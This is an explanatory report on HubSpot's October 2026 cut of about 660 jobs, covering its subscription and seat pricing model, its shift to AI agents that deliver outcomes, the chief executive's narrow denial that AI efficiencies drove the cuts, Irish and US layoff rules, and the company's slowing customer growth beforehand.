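# HubSpot's 660 job cuts and its shift to AI, October 2026

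## What is HubSpot, and how does it earn its money?

HubSpot is a software company headquartered in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It sells marketing, sales and customer service software to small and mid-sized businesses, nearly all of it by subscription, and took in $3.1 billion in 2025. On 6 October 2026 it said it would cut about 660 jobs, 7% of its workforce, as it moved to a new strategy built on artificial intelligence. Several possible explanations for the cuts involve how the company makes its money, especially the fact that its income depends partly on how many people its customers employ.

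### The product

HubSpot's core product is customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps a shared record of a company's customers, deals and contacts with them. Without a CRM, a salesperson's knowledge of a client tends to sit in an inbox or a private spreadsheet, and a colleague who calls the same client starts from nothing. When someone new fills in a form on a firm's website, for example, the software opens a record for that person. The firm then adds the marketing team's emails, the salesperson's calls, the price quoted and, if the sale goes through, any later complaints to the support desk. Anyone at the firm with access can read the whole history.

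HubSpot sells sets of tools, called hubs, that run on top of its database, Smart CRM. Its current product catalog lists six hubs. Marketing Hub sends bulk email, runs advertising campaigns and collects leads. Sales Hub tracks deals, books meetings and forecasts revenue. Service Hub handles support tickets and live chat. Content Hub builds websites and blogs, Data Hub combines a company's data from different systems, and Revenue Hub handles quotes, invoices and payments. Customers can buy one or more hubs, each of which comes in Starter, Professional and Enterprise plans, with more features at each higher price. HubSpot calls buyers of the upper two plans "Pro+" customers.

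HubSpot also offers a free version for up to two users, which helps it win customers because some free users later pay. Its customer count leaves out free users and includes only businesses with at least one paid subscription. The company tries to count a business with several subscriptions only once.

According to HubSpot's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the company targets "mid-market" firms that sell to other businesses, which it defines as those with 2 to 2,000 employees. At the end of 2025 it had 288,706 customers in more than 135 countries. About 53% of these customers were outside the United States, and they supplied 48% of revenue.

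HubSpot sells much of its software through other companies, which it calls Solutions Partners. These service firms recommend the software to their clients, help set it up and earn commission on it. Partners and the customers they referred made up roughly a quarter of HubSpot's customers in 2025 but accounted for 49% of its revenue, so on average they spend much more than other customers.

### Plans, seats and credits

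Subscriptions brought in 98% of revenue each year from 2023 to 2025. Most of the rest came from training, consulting and help with setup. Most subscriptions run for a year or less, so customers can regularly cut back or leave.

A customer's price depends mainly on its plan and number of seats. A seat is a paid licence for one named user. On 5 March 2024 HubSpot extended this pricing from part of its range to every hub and plan, and dropped the minimum number of seats for Sales Hub and Service Hub. Employees who only look at the records get a free view-only seat, while anyone who edits them needs a paid one. Existing customers kept their old terms at first and have been moving across in stages. On HubSpot's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) with investment analysts, Yamini Rangan, then chief executive, said the change would continue working through the existing customer base in 2026 and that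 she expected growth from it.

A hypothetical kitchen equipment wholesaler has ten salespeople, all using Sales Hub Professional. HubSpot charges $90 per seat per month for that plan on annual billing, so the wholesaler would pay $10,800 a year, plus a one-time setup fee of $1,500.

| The wholesaler's sales team | Seats | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | $10,800 |
| After hiring three people | 13 | $14,040 |
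| After cutting five jobs | 8 | $8,640 |

HubSpot's revenue from the wholesaler rises by 30% when the wholesaler hires, without HubSpot selling it a new product. If the wholesaler shrinks, its bill falls by 38%, even if the remaining staff like the software as much as before. The lower seat count takes effect only at renewal, because annual billing commits the customer for the full year.

Marketing Hub's revenue is less sensitive to customers' staffing. The Professional plan starts at $890 a month with three seats included, and each further seat costs $50. A marketing team that grows from three people to five adds only 11% to its bill, and one that shrinks from three to one saves nothing. The price also rises with the number of people the customer wants to market to, which has little to do with the size of its own staff. The link between customers' headcount and HubSpot's revenue is therefore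 strongest in sales and service, where most users need their own seat.

HubSpot later added a charge that does not depend on headcount. Customers spend credits, at one cent each, when its AI features do work for them. If software answers a support ticket that an employee would otherwise have answered, HubSpot may lose a seat but can still bill for the answer. Resonate's *HubSpot Pricing*, an outside guide, describes a newer model without separate hubs or base fees, which HubSpot began to offer new customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa on 1 October 2026.

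HubSpot's growth in recent years has come much more from adding customers than from charging each of them more. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the number of customers rose by 41%, from 205,091 to 288,706. Average subscription revenue per customer barely changed, from $11,384 in 2023 to $11,414 in 2025, probably held down by new customers who start on small plans. To keep growing this way, HubSpot has to keep finding new customers in large numbers.

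### Four measures

HubSpot reports its results in terms that need some explaining.

**Annual recurring revenue (ARR)** is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at a given time. If the wholesaler signs up for its ten seats on 1 December, ARR rises by $10,800 that day, although HubSpot will book only $900 of revenue before the year ends. Analysts also watch net new ARR, the amount by which ARR grows over a period. Rangan called it the leading indicator of growth and revenue the lagging one. For example, a company whose ARR grows by 20%, from $100 million to $120 million, must add $24 million the next year to grow by 20% again. If it adds only $21 million, ARR growth drops to 17.5%, and revenue growth will fall some months later.

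**Net revenue retention** compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid before, counting upgrades, downgrades and departures but not new customers. HubSpot calculates a rate for each month by taking the customers it had at the start and dividing what they are committed to pay at the end of the month by what they were committed to pay at the start. It then averages the monthly rates and converts the result to a yearly figure. If a group of customers is paying $100,000 at the start of a typical month and $100,200 at the end, the monthly rate is 100.2% and the yearly rate is about 102.4%. A rate above 100% means that upgrades add more revenue than downgrades and departures remove. HubSpot's rate was only slightly above that level, at 103.5% in 2025 and 101.8% in 2024, so a modest wave of seat reductions could bring it down to 100% or lower.

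**Non-GAAP operating margin** is operating profit as a share of revenue, leaving out costs such as stock-based pay (shares given to employees as part of their wages) and restructuring charges. GAAP stands for generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules. A company with $100 of revenue and $95 of costs has a GAAP margin of 5%. If $15 of those costs are excluded, its non-GAAP margin is 20%. HubSpot's finance chief, Kate Bueker, gave these same two margins for the second quarter of 2026 on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). When a company cuts jobs, the salaries it saves raise its non-GAAP margin, but the severance it pays is left out of the calculation.

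**Constant currency** growth is growth calculated as if exchange rates had not changed. Suppose a German customer pays €1,000 a month two years in a row, and the euro rises from $1.05 in the first year to $1.15 in the second. Revenue from that customer grows 9.5% in dollars but does not grow in constant currency. Nearly half of HubSpot's revenue comes from abroad, so the two growth rates can differ noticeably. HubSpot (2026) reported 2025 growth of 19% in dollars and 18% in constant currency. In the second quarter of 2026, the figures were 20% and 17%.

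### History and headcount

Brian Halligan and Dharmesh Shah founded HubSpot in 2005. They argued that a business should draw customers in with useful articles, search results and social media posts instead of interrupting them with advertisements and cold calls. They called this inbound marketing and wrote a book with that title. HubSpot's software gave small firms the tools to do it. The company began with marketing, added the other hubs over time, and listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2014.

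Halligan ran the company for 16 years, with Shah as technology chief. Its market value passed $30 billion in 2021, according to a company announcement cited by Dina (2026) in *HubSpot brings back co-founder Brian Halligan as CEO to 'refound' it*. That September Halligan handed over to Rangan. She had been HubSpot's chief customer officer, according to the company's notice of the change (Fleishman, *HubSpot's Next Chapter*). Halligan stayed on as executive chairman until May 2025 and kept his seat on the board after that. He returned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, five weeks after the job cuts.

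According to the company's summary in Reuters' *HubSpot co-founder Brian Halligan returns as CEO* (2026), customers rose from 135,000 to more than 311,000 during Rangan's five years, and revenue rose from $1.3 billion in 2021 to an expected $3.7 billion in 2026. Under GAAP, which counts stock-based pay as a cost, HubSpot lost $164.5 million in 2023, then made $4.6 million in 2024 and $45.9 million in 2025, or about 1.5 cents per dollar of 2025 revenue.

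Selling to hundreds of thousands of small firms takes a lot of people. HubSpot employs sales representatives who work by phone, email and video call, and others who look after the Solutions Partners. Customers who spend enough get a named customer success manager, who tries to keep them using the software and renewing. The rest rely mainly on online courses and forums. Every Professional and Enterprise subscription includes phone support. By its 2025 annual report, the company was already using AI in several of these jobs, including answering support tickets and deciding which sales leads to pursue first.

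HubSpot's full-time workforce grew by a little under 8% in 2025, from 8,246 to 8,882, while revenue grew by 19%. The increase of 636 people was slightly smaller than the 660 jobs the company said it would cut in October 2026. At the end of 2025, 5,724 employees worked in the Americas, 2,480 in Europe and 678 in the Asia Pacific region.

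## What did HubSpot announce, and what reasons did it give?

HubSpot's board authorised the job cuts on Thursday 1 October 2026. Yamini Rangan, the chief executive, told staff on Tuesday 6 October. The company also filed an 8-K, the report that US listed companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about important events, and attached a letter from Rangan. In the letter, she tied the cuts to a new strategy built on AI, but wrote that AI-related efficiencies had not driven the decision.

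The five-day gap between the board's decision and the announcement was normal. Under SEC rules, a company generally has four business days to report a restructuring with material costs, and HubSpot announced the cuts on the third, 6 October.

### The terms

HubSpot said it would eliminate about 660 roles, 7% of its workforce. It expects the cuts to be "substantially complete" by the end of March 2027, subject to local law and consultation requirements (Stan, 2026, *HubSpot to cut 660 jobs as the company pivots to AI*). It also expects one-time restructuring charges of $65 million to $75 million, mostly for severance and mostly in the fourth quarter of 2026.

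If 660 roles are 7% of the workforce, HubSpot had about 9,400 employees before the cuts.

| Date | Employees |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8,246 |
| End of 2025 | 8,882 |
| Before the cuts (implied) | about 9,400 |
| After the cuts (implied) | about 8,800 |

The last two figures are rough. HubSpot rounded its percentage, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6.5% to 7.5%, and the workforce before the cuts could have been between about 8,800 and 10,150. The final row also assumes that HubSpot neither hires nor loses anyone else in the meantime. Still, it is most likely that HubSpot added around 500 people in the first nine months of 2026 and that the cuts will return it to about its size at the start of the year.

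The charge averages roughly $98,000 to $114,000 per role. A typical departing employee will probably get less, because the total includes some costs other than severance, and pay and notice rules differ between countries.

The charge is small relative to HubSpot's revenue, which was nearly $912 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but large relative to its GAAP profit, which was only $45.9 million for all of 2025. In a quarter like the second quarter of 2026, a $70 million charge would turn the 5% GAAP operating margin into a loss of nearly 3% and leave the 20% non-GAAP margin unchanged.

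HubSpot can book most of the cost in 2026, even though some employees will leave in 2027, because companies generally record severance once they have committed to a plan and can estimate its cost. HubSpot warned investors that consultation rules could change the timing of the charges.

HubSpot reaffirmed its revenue forecast on the day it announced the cuts. *HubSpot (NYSE:HUBS) Issues Q3 2026 Earnings Guidance* (Wallace, 2026) gives the third-quarter range as $924 million to $925 million, in line with the $925.2 million that analysts expected. The quarter had ended on 30 September, so HubSpot was mostly describing revenue it had already earned.

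Any forecast for the rest of the year was also fairly safe, because nearly all of HubSpot's revenue comes from subscriptions, and customers had already signed most of the ones that would count towards the fourth quarter. Even severe disruption to the sales team would barely reduce revenue before January. The reaffirmed guidance is therefore decent evidence that HubSpot was not cutting jobs in response to a sudden drop in sales that autumn, but it doesn't show whether the company can sell as much with 660 fewer people, because any effect on revenue would show up in 2027.

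### The new strategy

In the letter, which Stan quotes, Rangan said HubSpot had gone from building software to help its customers grow to "delivering outcomes for them with AI".

Suppose a buyer writes to a kitchen equipment wholesaler about a broken oven. Under the older approach, HubSpot supplies the software that the wholesaler's support staff use to read the complaint, look up the order and type a reply. Under the newer one, HubSpot supplies an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The agent looks up the order and answers the buyer itself. The wholesaler is then paying to have the complaint handled, rather than for a tool its staff use to handle it.

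Rangan had been making this argument before the cuts. Constellation Research's *HubSpot's strategy*, an article on the company's Inbound conference and AI plans, reports her saying that HubSpot was "moving from delivering software to delivering work" and that customers now expected it to resolve tickets, write blogs and schedule meetings as a coworker would. With the second-quarter results in August 2026, she said the last 20 years had been about helping teams do more work with software, and the next 20 would be about helping them get better outcomes with AI, according to Constellation Research's *HubSpot sees turbulence ahead due to outcome-based pricing shift, AI budget scrutiny*.

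The strategy was already in place in August, so Rangan did not invent it to explain the layoffs. But it cannot by itself explain why the cuts came in October.

The strategy also doesn't explain the job cuts by itself. Rangan's sentence is about what HubSpot sells, and a company that sells outcomes might well need more people, such as engineers to build the agents and specialists to get them working at each customer. The strategy explains cutting 660 roles only if the new product made some employees' work less useful, or if HubSpot wanted to spend their salaries on something else.

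If HubSpot mainly needs different skills, it should hire for new roles over the following year and its workforce should recover. If it needs fewer people, its workforce should stay near 8,800 or keep falling. The 8-K's figures fit either case because they cover only the roles HubSpot is eliminating and the cost of eliminating them.

### The flatter structure

Puri (2026) reports in *HubSpot Axes 660 Jobs as AI Reshapes Company* that HubSpot is also reorganising around a flatter structure. A flatter company has fewer layers of managers, and each manager usually supervises more people.

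Having each manager supervise more people can remove a lot of jobs without any change in technology. Suppose a company has 4,096 employees who manage nobody. If each manager supervises eight people, the company needs 585 managers (512 first-line managers, 64 above them, eight above those and one chief executive). If each supervises 16, it needs 273 (256, 16 and one). The change removes 312 jobs and a layer of management, while the 4,096 employees do the same work as before.

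Companies that remove layers of management usually hope to make decisions faster because fewer people have to approve them, but each remaining manager then has less time for each employee. A flatter structure could account for many of HubSpot's 660 job cuts or only a few, depending on how many were management jobs. A company with no AI strategy could remove a layer of managers for the same reasons.

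### The denial

Rangan also said that the decision "is not driven by AI-related efficiencies". This is compatible with the AI strategy announced in the same memo, although the pairing does look odd, as Stan remarks. A carmaker that switches to electric cars may dismiss engine specialists because its new cars have no engine. Those cuts result from a new technology but not from an efficiency, as they would if the carmaker dismissed welders because it had bought robots to do the welding. Rangan was saying that HubSpot's cuts are like those of the engine specialists.

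Read this way, her denial is quite narrow. It rules out the explanation that HubSpot's own employees, or software working in their place, now get the same work done with fewer people thanks to AI, and that the company cut 660 jobs for that reason. Several other explanations that involve AI would survive it:

- HubSpot wants to spend more on building AI products and is cutting salaries to pay for it.
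- AI is changing what customers will buy, so some of HubSpot's teams are working on the wrong things.
- Customers are using AI to get by with fewer employees of their own, and so need fewer seats.
- HubSpot expects AI to take over some of its employees' work later and is cutting ahead of time. Whether Rangan meant "efficiencies" to cover future savings as well as present ones is unclear.

The word "driven" also matters, because someone could truthfully say that AI efficiencies did not drive a decision even if they were a lesser cause that made it easier.

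HubSpot had already told investors that it used AI to answer support tickets and choose which sales leads to pursue. In conference-season remarks that Constellation Research reported, Rangan said HubSpot was "transforming as a company to be AI first". She denied only that savings from this kind of use were the reason for these cuts.

### The headlines

Most headlines had room for at most one reason, and in several that reason was AI. Stan's headline included the words "as the company pivots to AI", although the article quotes the denial and devotes much of its space to Irish employment law. CBS News' *HubSpot layoffs to affect 660 employees at Cambridge-based company amid AI shift* was worded similarly. "Amid" connects the layoffs with the AI shift without saying that one caused the other. A hurried reader could easily take either headline to mean that AI was now doing the work of 660 people,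 which is the one explanation Rangan had ruled out.

Puri's headline, "Despite CEO Denying AI Is Behind Layoffs", makes Rangan's denial broader than it was, since she tied the layoffs to an AI strategy. Puri's opening paragraph is more exact. It gives the AI strategy as the purpose of the reorganisation, then reports Rangan's denial that efficiencies drove it.

Some outlets left AI out of their headlines. The German news service IT-Times, in *HubSpot* (2026), attributed the layoffs to a "strategische Neuausrichtung", or strategic realignment, and mentioned AI only in the summary underneath. Its headline is arguably closer to Rangan's own account than the English headlines are, though less informative. The headline of Pudhari News' *HubSpot Layoffs 2026*, in Marathi, focused on the shock of the cuts and the comfort of the exit package. Its English summary reported a new focus on "AI customer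 service", which is too narrow because HubSpot also sells software for other areas, and Rangan had written about outcomes for customers in general.

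## Whose jobs are going, where, and under what rules?

HubSpot gave a worldwide total for the job cuts but no breakdown. The day after the announcement, Stan reported that the company had not said where the 660 jobs would go. More is known about the severance terms and the applicable employment laws, which differ a lot between Dublin and Cambridge.

### Roles and places

The best clue to the roles is HubSpot's plan for a flatter structure, which implies that some of the 660 are managers.

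The 660 job cuts are a global figure, though the CBS News headline, about "660 employees at Cambridge-based company", could be read as meaning they are all in Cambridge. More than a third of HubSpot's employees work outside the Americas. If HubSpot cut every region by the same share, about 425 of the jobs would go in the Americas, 185 in Europe and 50 in the Asia Pacific region. The real split will almost certainly differ, because companies usually cut particular teams, and teams cluster in particular offices. But these figures are a useful benchmark for checking which laws HubSpot is likely to trigger.

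In its last such layoff, in January 2023, HubSpot cut about 500 of its 7,400 employees, also 7%. It did not specify the locations then either, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that keeps a database of large job cuts.

Dublin has the most obvious stake in the cuts of any European city. HubSpot announced its European headquarters there in 2012 and promised 150 jobs. By 2018 it had agreed, through its Irish subsidiary, to lease about 112,000 square feet on Sir John Rogerson's Quay (HubSpot, 2018). It had about 1,000 staff in Ireland by early 2023, more than a tenth of its workforce, according to figures Stan cites from IDA Ireland, the state agency for attracting foreign companies.

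### The severance package

Puri reports that departing employees can get up to 30 weeks of base pay, plus health benefits and career support. Base pay excludes commission and shares, so some employees would get less than they usually earn in that time. For example, if a salesperson earns $80,000 in salary and usually another $80,000 in commission, 30 weeks of base pay is about $46,000, or 15 weeks of their normal earnings.

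Thirty weeks is also a maximum. Employers often base the number of weeks on length of service or seniority, and if HubSpot does, a recent hire would get far fewer. Still, the average package seems fairly generous, judging by HubSpot's own cost estimate of roughly $98,000 to $114,000 per role. If that money covered only 30 weeks of base pay, the average salary of those cut would be roughly $171,000 to $197,000. Health cover, payroll taxes and other costs must account for some of it, but the sum is still hard to reach unless many of the employees are well paid or get close to the full 30 weeks. Cutting a lot of managers would help to explain it.

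The package looks more generous than the one in 2023. In the 8-K for that round, HubSpot (2023) estimated severance costs at $24 million to $31 million, or about $48,000 to $62,000 for each of the 500 employees. The 2026 charge per role is around twice as high, though not quite all of it is severance.

Part of the increase probably comes from longer severance payments. HubSpot (2023) told staff that severance would last up to five months, and the maximum is now 30 weeks, or nearly seven months. That is a rise of less than 40%, so it can't explain a doubling by itself. Higher salaries, longer service or more senior staff could explain the rest.

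The 2023 message also went into detail about things other than pay:

- HubSpot extended medical benefits through the severance period where local rules allowed it.
- Employees got access to mental health support and career coaching.
- HubSpot brought forward the dates on which employees' shares became theirs, up to 1 April 2023. It also waived the initial waiting period for anyone who had been there less than six months.
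- Employees could keep their laptops.

HubSpot warned at the time that support would vary by region. Some variation is unavoidable, since an American employee who loses employer health insurance is worse off than an Irish one who can use a public health system. These terms applied to the earlier round, and employees leaving in 2026 may not get the same ones.

The law also guarantees some employees minimum severance pay. In Ireland, anyone with at least two years' service can claim two weeks' pay for each year worked plus one extra week, with weekly pay capped at €600. At that cap, an employee with ten years' service would be owed €12,600. US federal law doesn't require severance, so American employees depend on what HubSpot offers or has already promised in a contract.

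American employers usually make severance conditional on a promise not to sue. When they ask this of a group of employees, federal law gives those aged 40 or over at least 45 days to consider the offer and another seven to change their minds. The employer must also give them the job titles and ages of the people it did and did not select in the part of the company under review. Some of HubSpot's American employees may therefore learn more about who is leaving than the company has told the public.

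### The Irish rules

The caveat about local law and consultation in HubSpot's 8-K has legal consequences in Dublin, but it doesn't suggest that Dublin will lose an especially large number of jobs. Multinational companies use similar wording whenever they cut jobs in several countries, though Stan points to Dublin and argues that the caveat is not boilerplate.

Irish law has special rules for a collective redundancy, a dismissal of enough people within a set period to trigger duties to consult staff and notify the state. As Stan sets out the rules, an employer with 300 or more staff reaches the threshold when it proposes 30 redundancies within 30 days. It then has to observe two waiting periods:

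1. It must start consulting at least 30 days before it gives anyone notice of dismissal.
2. It must notify the minister responsible for employment, and no dismissal can take effect until 30 days after that.

The two periods can run at the same time. An employer that opens consultation and writes to the minister on the same day has to wait 30 days, not 60, before it can give notice.

HubSpot would probably reach the threshold of 30 redundancies. If it still has about 1,000 employees in Ireland, cutting 7% of them would mean about 70. To stay below 30, it would have to spare Dublin most of those cuts or spread them over several months.

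Consultation means talking to employees' representatives about whether the company can avoid some of the redundancies or soften their effects. The employer has to try to reach agreement, but it can go ahead if the talks fail. It also has to tell the representatives why it is cutting jobs, how many and what types of jobs are involved, and how it will choose whom to lay off. The Dublin representatives should therefore get a local breakdown even if HubSpot never publishes one. Staff who have no union or elected representatives need to choose some first, which can add days or weeks.

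TikTok went through a similar process in Dublin a few months earlier. The Irish Times' *TikTok eyes 300 redundancies in Dublin* (2026) reported on 1 July that the company planned to restructure its Irish operation. TikTok had around 2,000 employees in the country, according to Connaught Telegraph's *TikTok eyes 300 redundancies in Dublin* (2026), so the 300 proposed redundancies amounted to about 15% of them. Stan notes that the plan was expressly subject to consultation with staff and their union. TikTok's example shows that a company can publish a local number before it consults, as long as it presents the number as a proposal, so Irish law did not force HubSpot to withhold its own.

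An employer that ignores the Irish rules commits a criminal offence and risks a fine of up to €250,000, according to Stan. Employees can also claim compensation of up to four weeks' pay each.

Stan adds that EU rules are getting stricter. A new directive, 2025/2450, strengthens European Works Councils, which represent the staff of large multinational companies across borders. Member states have until 1 January 2028 to write it into national law, nine months after HubSpot expects to finish the cuts, so it is unlikely to affect them.

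### The American rules

The main US law on large layoffs is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 (the WARN Act). Employers with at least 100 full-time employees must give 60 days' written notice of a large layoff to the employees or their union, the state and the local government.

A company of HubSpot's size can easily cut hundreds of jobs without triggering the Act, because the thresholds apply to each site separately. A layoff counts if, within 30 days, it removes:

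- at least 500 full-time employees at one site, or
- 50 to 499 full-time employees, if they make up at least a third of the full-time staff there.

The Act also applies when an employer closes a site, or a distinct operating unit within one, and at least 50 full-time employees lose their jobs. Employers can't avoid these thresholds just by splitting a layoff into batches, because batches within 90 days generally count together unless they have separate causes.

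A 7% cut spread evenly across HubSpot would fall well short of both layoff thresholds. It would eliminate about 425 jobs in the Americas, which is under 500 even if every employee there belonged to the Cambridge office. To reach 500, HubSpot would have to make three quarters of its worldwide cuts in Cambridge. The Act would more plausibly apply if HubSpot closed an entire department of 50 or more people there.

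So the same percentage cut would probably trigger the collective rules in Dublin but not in Cambridge. American employees whose layoffs fall below the thresholds have no federal right to advance notice, and most can be dismissed on the day they are told. Massachusetts law requires the employer to pay their final wages, including pay for unused holiday, on the day of dismissal.

Even when the WARN Act applies, it requires much less than Irish law does. The employer has to announce its decision but doesn't have to discuss it with anyone, look for alternatives, pay severance or get the government's permission. It can send people home immediately and keep paying them for the 60-day notice period.

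Breaking the Act can nevertheless be expensive. The employer owes each affected employee back pay and benefits for up to 60 days, and can face a civil penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to notify the local government. For 500 employees on $150,000 a year, 60 days of back pay alone would come to around $12 million, far more than the maximum Irish fine. But this is roughly what the employer would have paid in wages if it had given proper notice, so a company in a hurry can choose to pay the penalty instead. That choice is harder to make when the breach is a criminal offence, as it is in Ireland.

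### The earliest exit dates

Suppose HubSpot's cuts meet the thresholds in both cities and it starts both processes on 6 October 2026, the day of the announcement. In Dublin, it opens consultation with representatives already in place and notifies the minister. In Cambridge, it gives employees and the authorities WARN notices.

Dublin employees also get individual notice once the 30 days are over. The legal minimum is one week for those with under two years' service, two weeks from two years, four from five years, six from ten years and eight from 15 years. Few Dublin employees could have served 15 years, because HubSpot announced the office in 2012.

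| Date | Dublin | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Consultation starts | Employees receive 60 days' notice |
| 5 November | HubSpot can give the first individual notices | |
| 12 November | Employees with under two years' service can leave | |
| 19 November | Two to five years' service | |
| 3 December | Five to ten years' service | |
| 5 December | | Employment can end |
| 17 December | Ten to 15 years' service | |

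On these assumptions, a recent hire in Dublin could leave the payroll more than three weeks before anyone in Cambridge. An Irish employee who accepts pay in place of notice could leave earlier, on 5 November. Many office contracts provide a month's notice instead of the legal minimum. A Dublin employee with such a contract would leave on 5 December, the same day as a colleague in Cambridge.

The two systems are less alike than the dates make them look. On 6 October the Cambridge employees already know they have lost their jobs, and may have stopped working. The Dublin employees know only that their jobs are at risk, and their representatives have a month to argue for keeping some of those jobs. If the Cambridge cuts fell below the WARN thresholds, employment there could end as early as 6 October.

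The formal end date can matter to foreign employees in the United States. Those on an H-1B visa, a common work permit for skilled staff, generally have up to 60 days after their employment ends to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Staying on the payroll for 60 days without having to work could double the time they have to find a sponsor.

HubSpot gave itself until the end of March 2027, although the minimum timetables under both laws end before Christmas. Eurofound listed the 2023 cuts as running only from 1 February to 31 March of that year. The process can take longer in other European countries. In France, works councils can have up to two months to respond to a plan for fewer than 100 dismissals, and up to four months for 250 or more. HubSpot may also want some employees to stay until they have handed over their customers or finished a project, or it may have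 left room for talks that overrun.

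## How was HubSpot's business doing before the cuts?

HubSpot's revenue and profits were still growing when it announced the cuts. But it was gaining customers at about half the pace of the previous two years, and existing customers were becoming more careful with their money. Its shares had lost about 45% of their value since the start of the year.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
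| Revenue | $881.0 million | $911.7 million | $947.6 million |
| Growth on a year earlier, in dollars | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| Net new customers | 10,800 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| Net revenue retention | | 102% | 101% |
| Non-GAAP operating margin | 18% | 20% | 23% |

The third quarter ended on 30 September, the day before the board authorised the cuts, so the layoffs did not contribute to the 23% margin. HubSpot published the results on 4 November, the date of dpa-AFX's *HubSpot Inc. Reveals Rise In Q3 Income* (2026).

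### Revenue and profit

Revenue growth slowed less than the table suggests, because exchange rates had raised the first-quarter figure. In constant currency, growth slipped from 18.2% in the first quarter to 17.5% in the second. Constant-currency growth probably held up in the third quarter too. In August HubSpot had forecast third-quarter growth of 14% in dollars and 15% in constant currency, and actual dollar growth was three points above that forecast. Revenue was about $23 million higher than the forecast HubSpot repeated on the day of the cuts.

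Profit grew much faster than revenue. HubSpot's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows second-quarter GAAP operating income of $43.3 million, compared with a loss of $24.6 million a year earlier. Byerly's *What HubSpot (HUBS) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that the GAAP operating margin reached 8% in the third quarter.

Kate Bueker, the finance chief, said the second-quarter non-GAAP margin rose because of disciplined spending on headcount, partly offset by AI costs. The accounts fit her description. Research and development cost $226 million, 5% less than a year earlier, and general and administrative costs also fell slightly. The direct cost of providing subscriptions rose by 37%, nearly twice as fast as subscription revenue. That cost would normally include the computing for HubSpot's AI features, but the company did not say how much of the increase came from AI.

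HubSpot was therefore holding down its spending on staff well before October. Its workforce probably still grew by about 6% in the first nine months of the year, but revenue grew about three times as fast.

### New customers and renewals

Customer growth weakened much faster than revenue. HubSpot gained an average of about 10,500 customers a quarter in 2024 and 2025, and slightly more in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it expected to gain 9,000 to 10,000 but gained 7,000. It then lowered its forecast to 5,000 to 6,000 a quarter, and gained 5,300 in the third quarter.

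These are net figures, so they can swing more than sales do. If a company wins 20,000 customers in one quarter and loses 10,000, its net gain is 10,000. If it wins 15,000 the next quarter and again loses 10,000, its net gain falls by 50%, although its sales to new customers fell by only 25%.

The count also gives a tiny firm on a Starter plan the same weight as a company with 500 seats. Bueker said in November that smaller customers, who were more sensitive to price, had a disproportionate effect on the count. HubSpot was doing better with larger customers. In the second quarter, the number of deals worth more than $120,000 a year rose by 38%, and average subscription revenue per customer rose by 2% in constant currency. The fall in customer gains therefore overstates the damage to revenue, but it is still serious for a company that had grown mainly by adding customers.

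Net revenue retention was also weakening. On HubSpot's August call, Bueker split it into customer dollar retention, which measures how much revenue stays when some customers leave, and the net effect of upgrades and downgrades among the customers who remain. Customer dollar retention was steady in the high 80s. If departures reduce $100 of revenue to $88, the remaining customers have to add $14 to reach the second quarter's 102%. They were adding less than before because some moved to cheaper terms when they renewed their subscriptions.

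The decline came mainly from weaker sales of additional hubs, more expensive plans and larger marketing contact lists to existing customers. Bueker said in August that customers were still adding seats on balance, and Byerly reports that this remained true in the third quarter. So if HubSpot's customers were using AI to get by with fewer employees, the effect was not yet large enough to reduce their total number of seats.

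### Why sales slowed

HubSpot's executives blamed the second-quarter shortfall partly on their own decisions. In April the company began offering free trials of several AI agents, lowered the prices of many of them and started charging for some based on results. Rangan said customers wanted to see an agent work with their own data before they bought it. She said HubSpot knew the trials would slow sales but expected them to increase AI use later. The lower prices also reduced what HubSpot earned from customers already buying credits.

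The other cause was that customers responded to unpredictable AI bills by looking for savings when they renewed with HubSpot. Developers of AI models usually charge businesses by the token, a small piece of text, so a company whose staff or software uses more AI than planned gets a larger bill. Rangan said unpredictable bills from across the industry were squeezing the budgets that also pay for HubSpot.

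New customers were taking longer to decide. Purchases that a vice president of marketing could once have approved now sometimes went to the chief executive or the board. Rangan described a company that was replacing another supplier's CRM with more than 500 HubSpot seats. The purchase went ahead, but budget approval took two weeks longer than usual. Small firms involved fewer people in these decisions but were also checking purchases more closely.

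The two causes are hard to separate, because HubSpot introduced trials and lower prices in response to customers' hesitation. HubSpot gave no estimate of how much each contributed. It may not have foreseen the full effect of its changes, even if they were deliberate. Both Rangan and Bueker said the quarter they had expected "did not fully materialize".

HubSpot's customer gains fell again in the third quarter, which a one-time slowdown in buying decisions can't explain. Suppose a company signs 3,000 customers a month, and from April each takes a month longer to decide. It signs 6,000 in the second quarter instead of 9,000, because June's customers sign in July. In the third quarter it is back to 9,000. Since HubSpot's gains kept falling, either the delays kept getting longer or some of the buyers never signed. There is some evidence for longer delays. According to Walen (2026), in *HubSpot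 (NYSE:HUBS) Issues Earnings Results*, both budget pressure and long buying cycles intensified that quarter.

On the November call, Rangan also said that AI was changing how buyers discover software. This is a problem for HubSpot, which grew through inbound marketing. A business owner who searched the web for advice on tracking sales leads might once have landed on a HubSpot article and signed up for the free version. If a chatbot answers the question instead, the owner may never visit HubSpot's site. Rangan said newer sources of demand had not yet made up for the loss. Trials and cheaper agents would do little to help, because they only matter once a buyer has found HubSpot.

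### Analysts' doubts

Several analysts on the August call doubted that the slowdown would be short. Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs compared it with the period after the pandemic, when software companies kept waiting for demand to recover but the weaker demand turned out to be lasting. She asked when things would improve. Rangan said customers would grow more comfortable as they saw other companies benefit from AI, but gave no date.

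Jackson Ader of KeyBanc asked Rangan what customers were buying instead of HubSpot, and why she thought this was temporary. Rangan answered that many companies had spent heavily on AI without checking whether it was worth it, and that in a coming "sorting phase" they would move their spending to products with clear results. That is plausible, but it would help HubSpot only if customers chose its products. If they decide that general AI tools give them better value than their CRM, this shift would hurt HubSpot.

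Siti Panigrahi of Mizuho asked how customers were paying for AI, and whether they were asking for discounts on the older products to do it. Rangan said some were swapping seats for credits, which HubSpot allowed. A customer who does this may be using more AI without paying HubSpot more in total.

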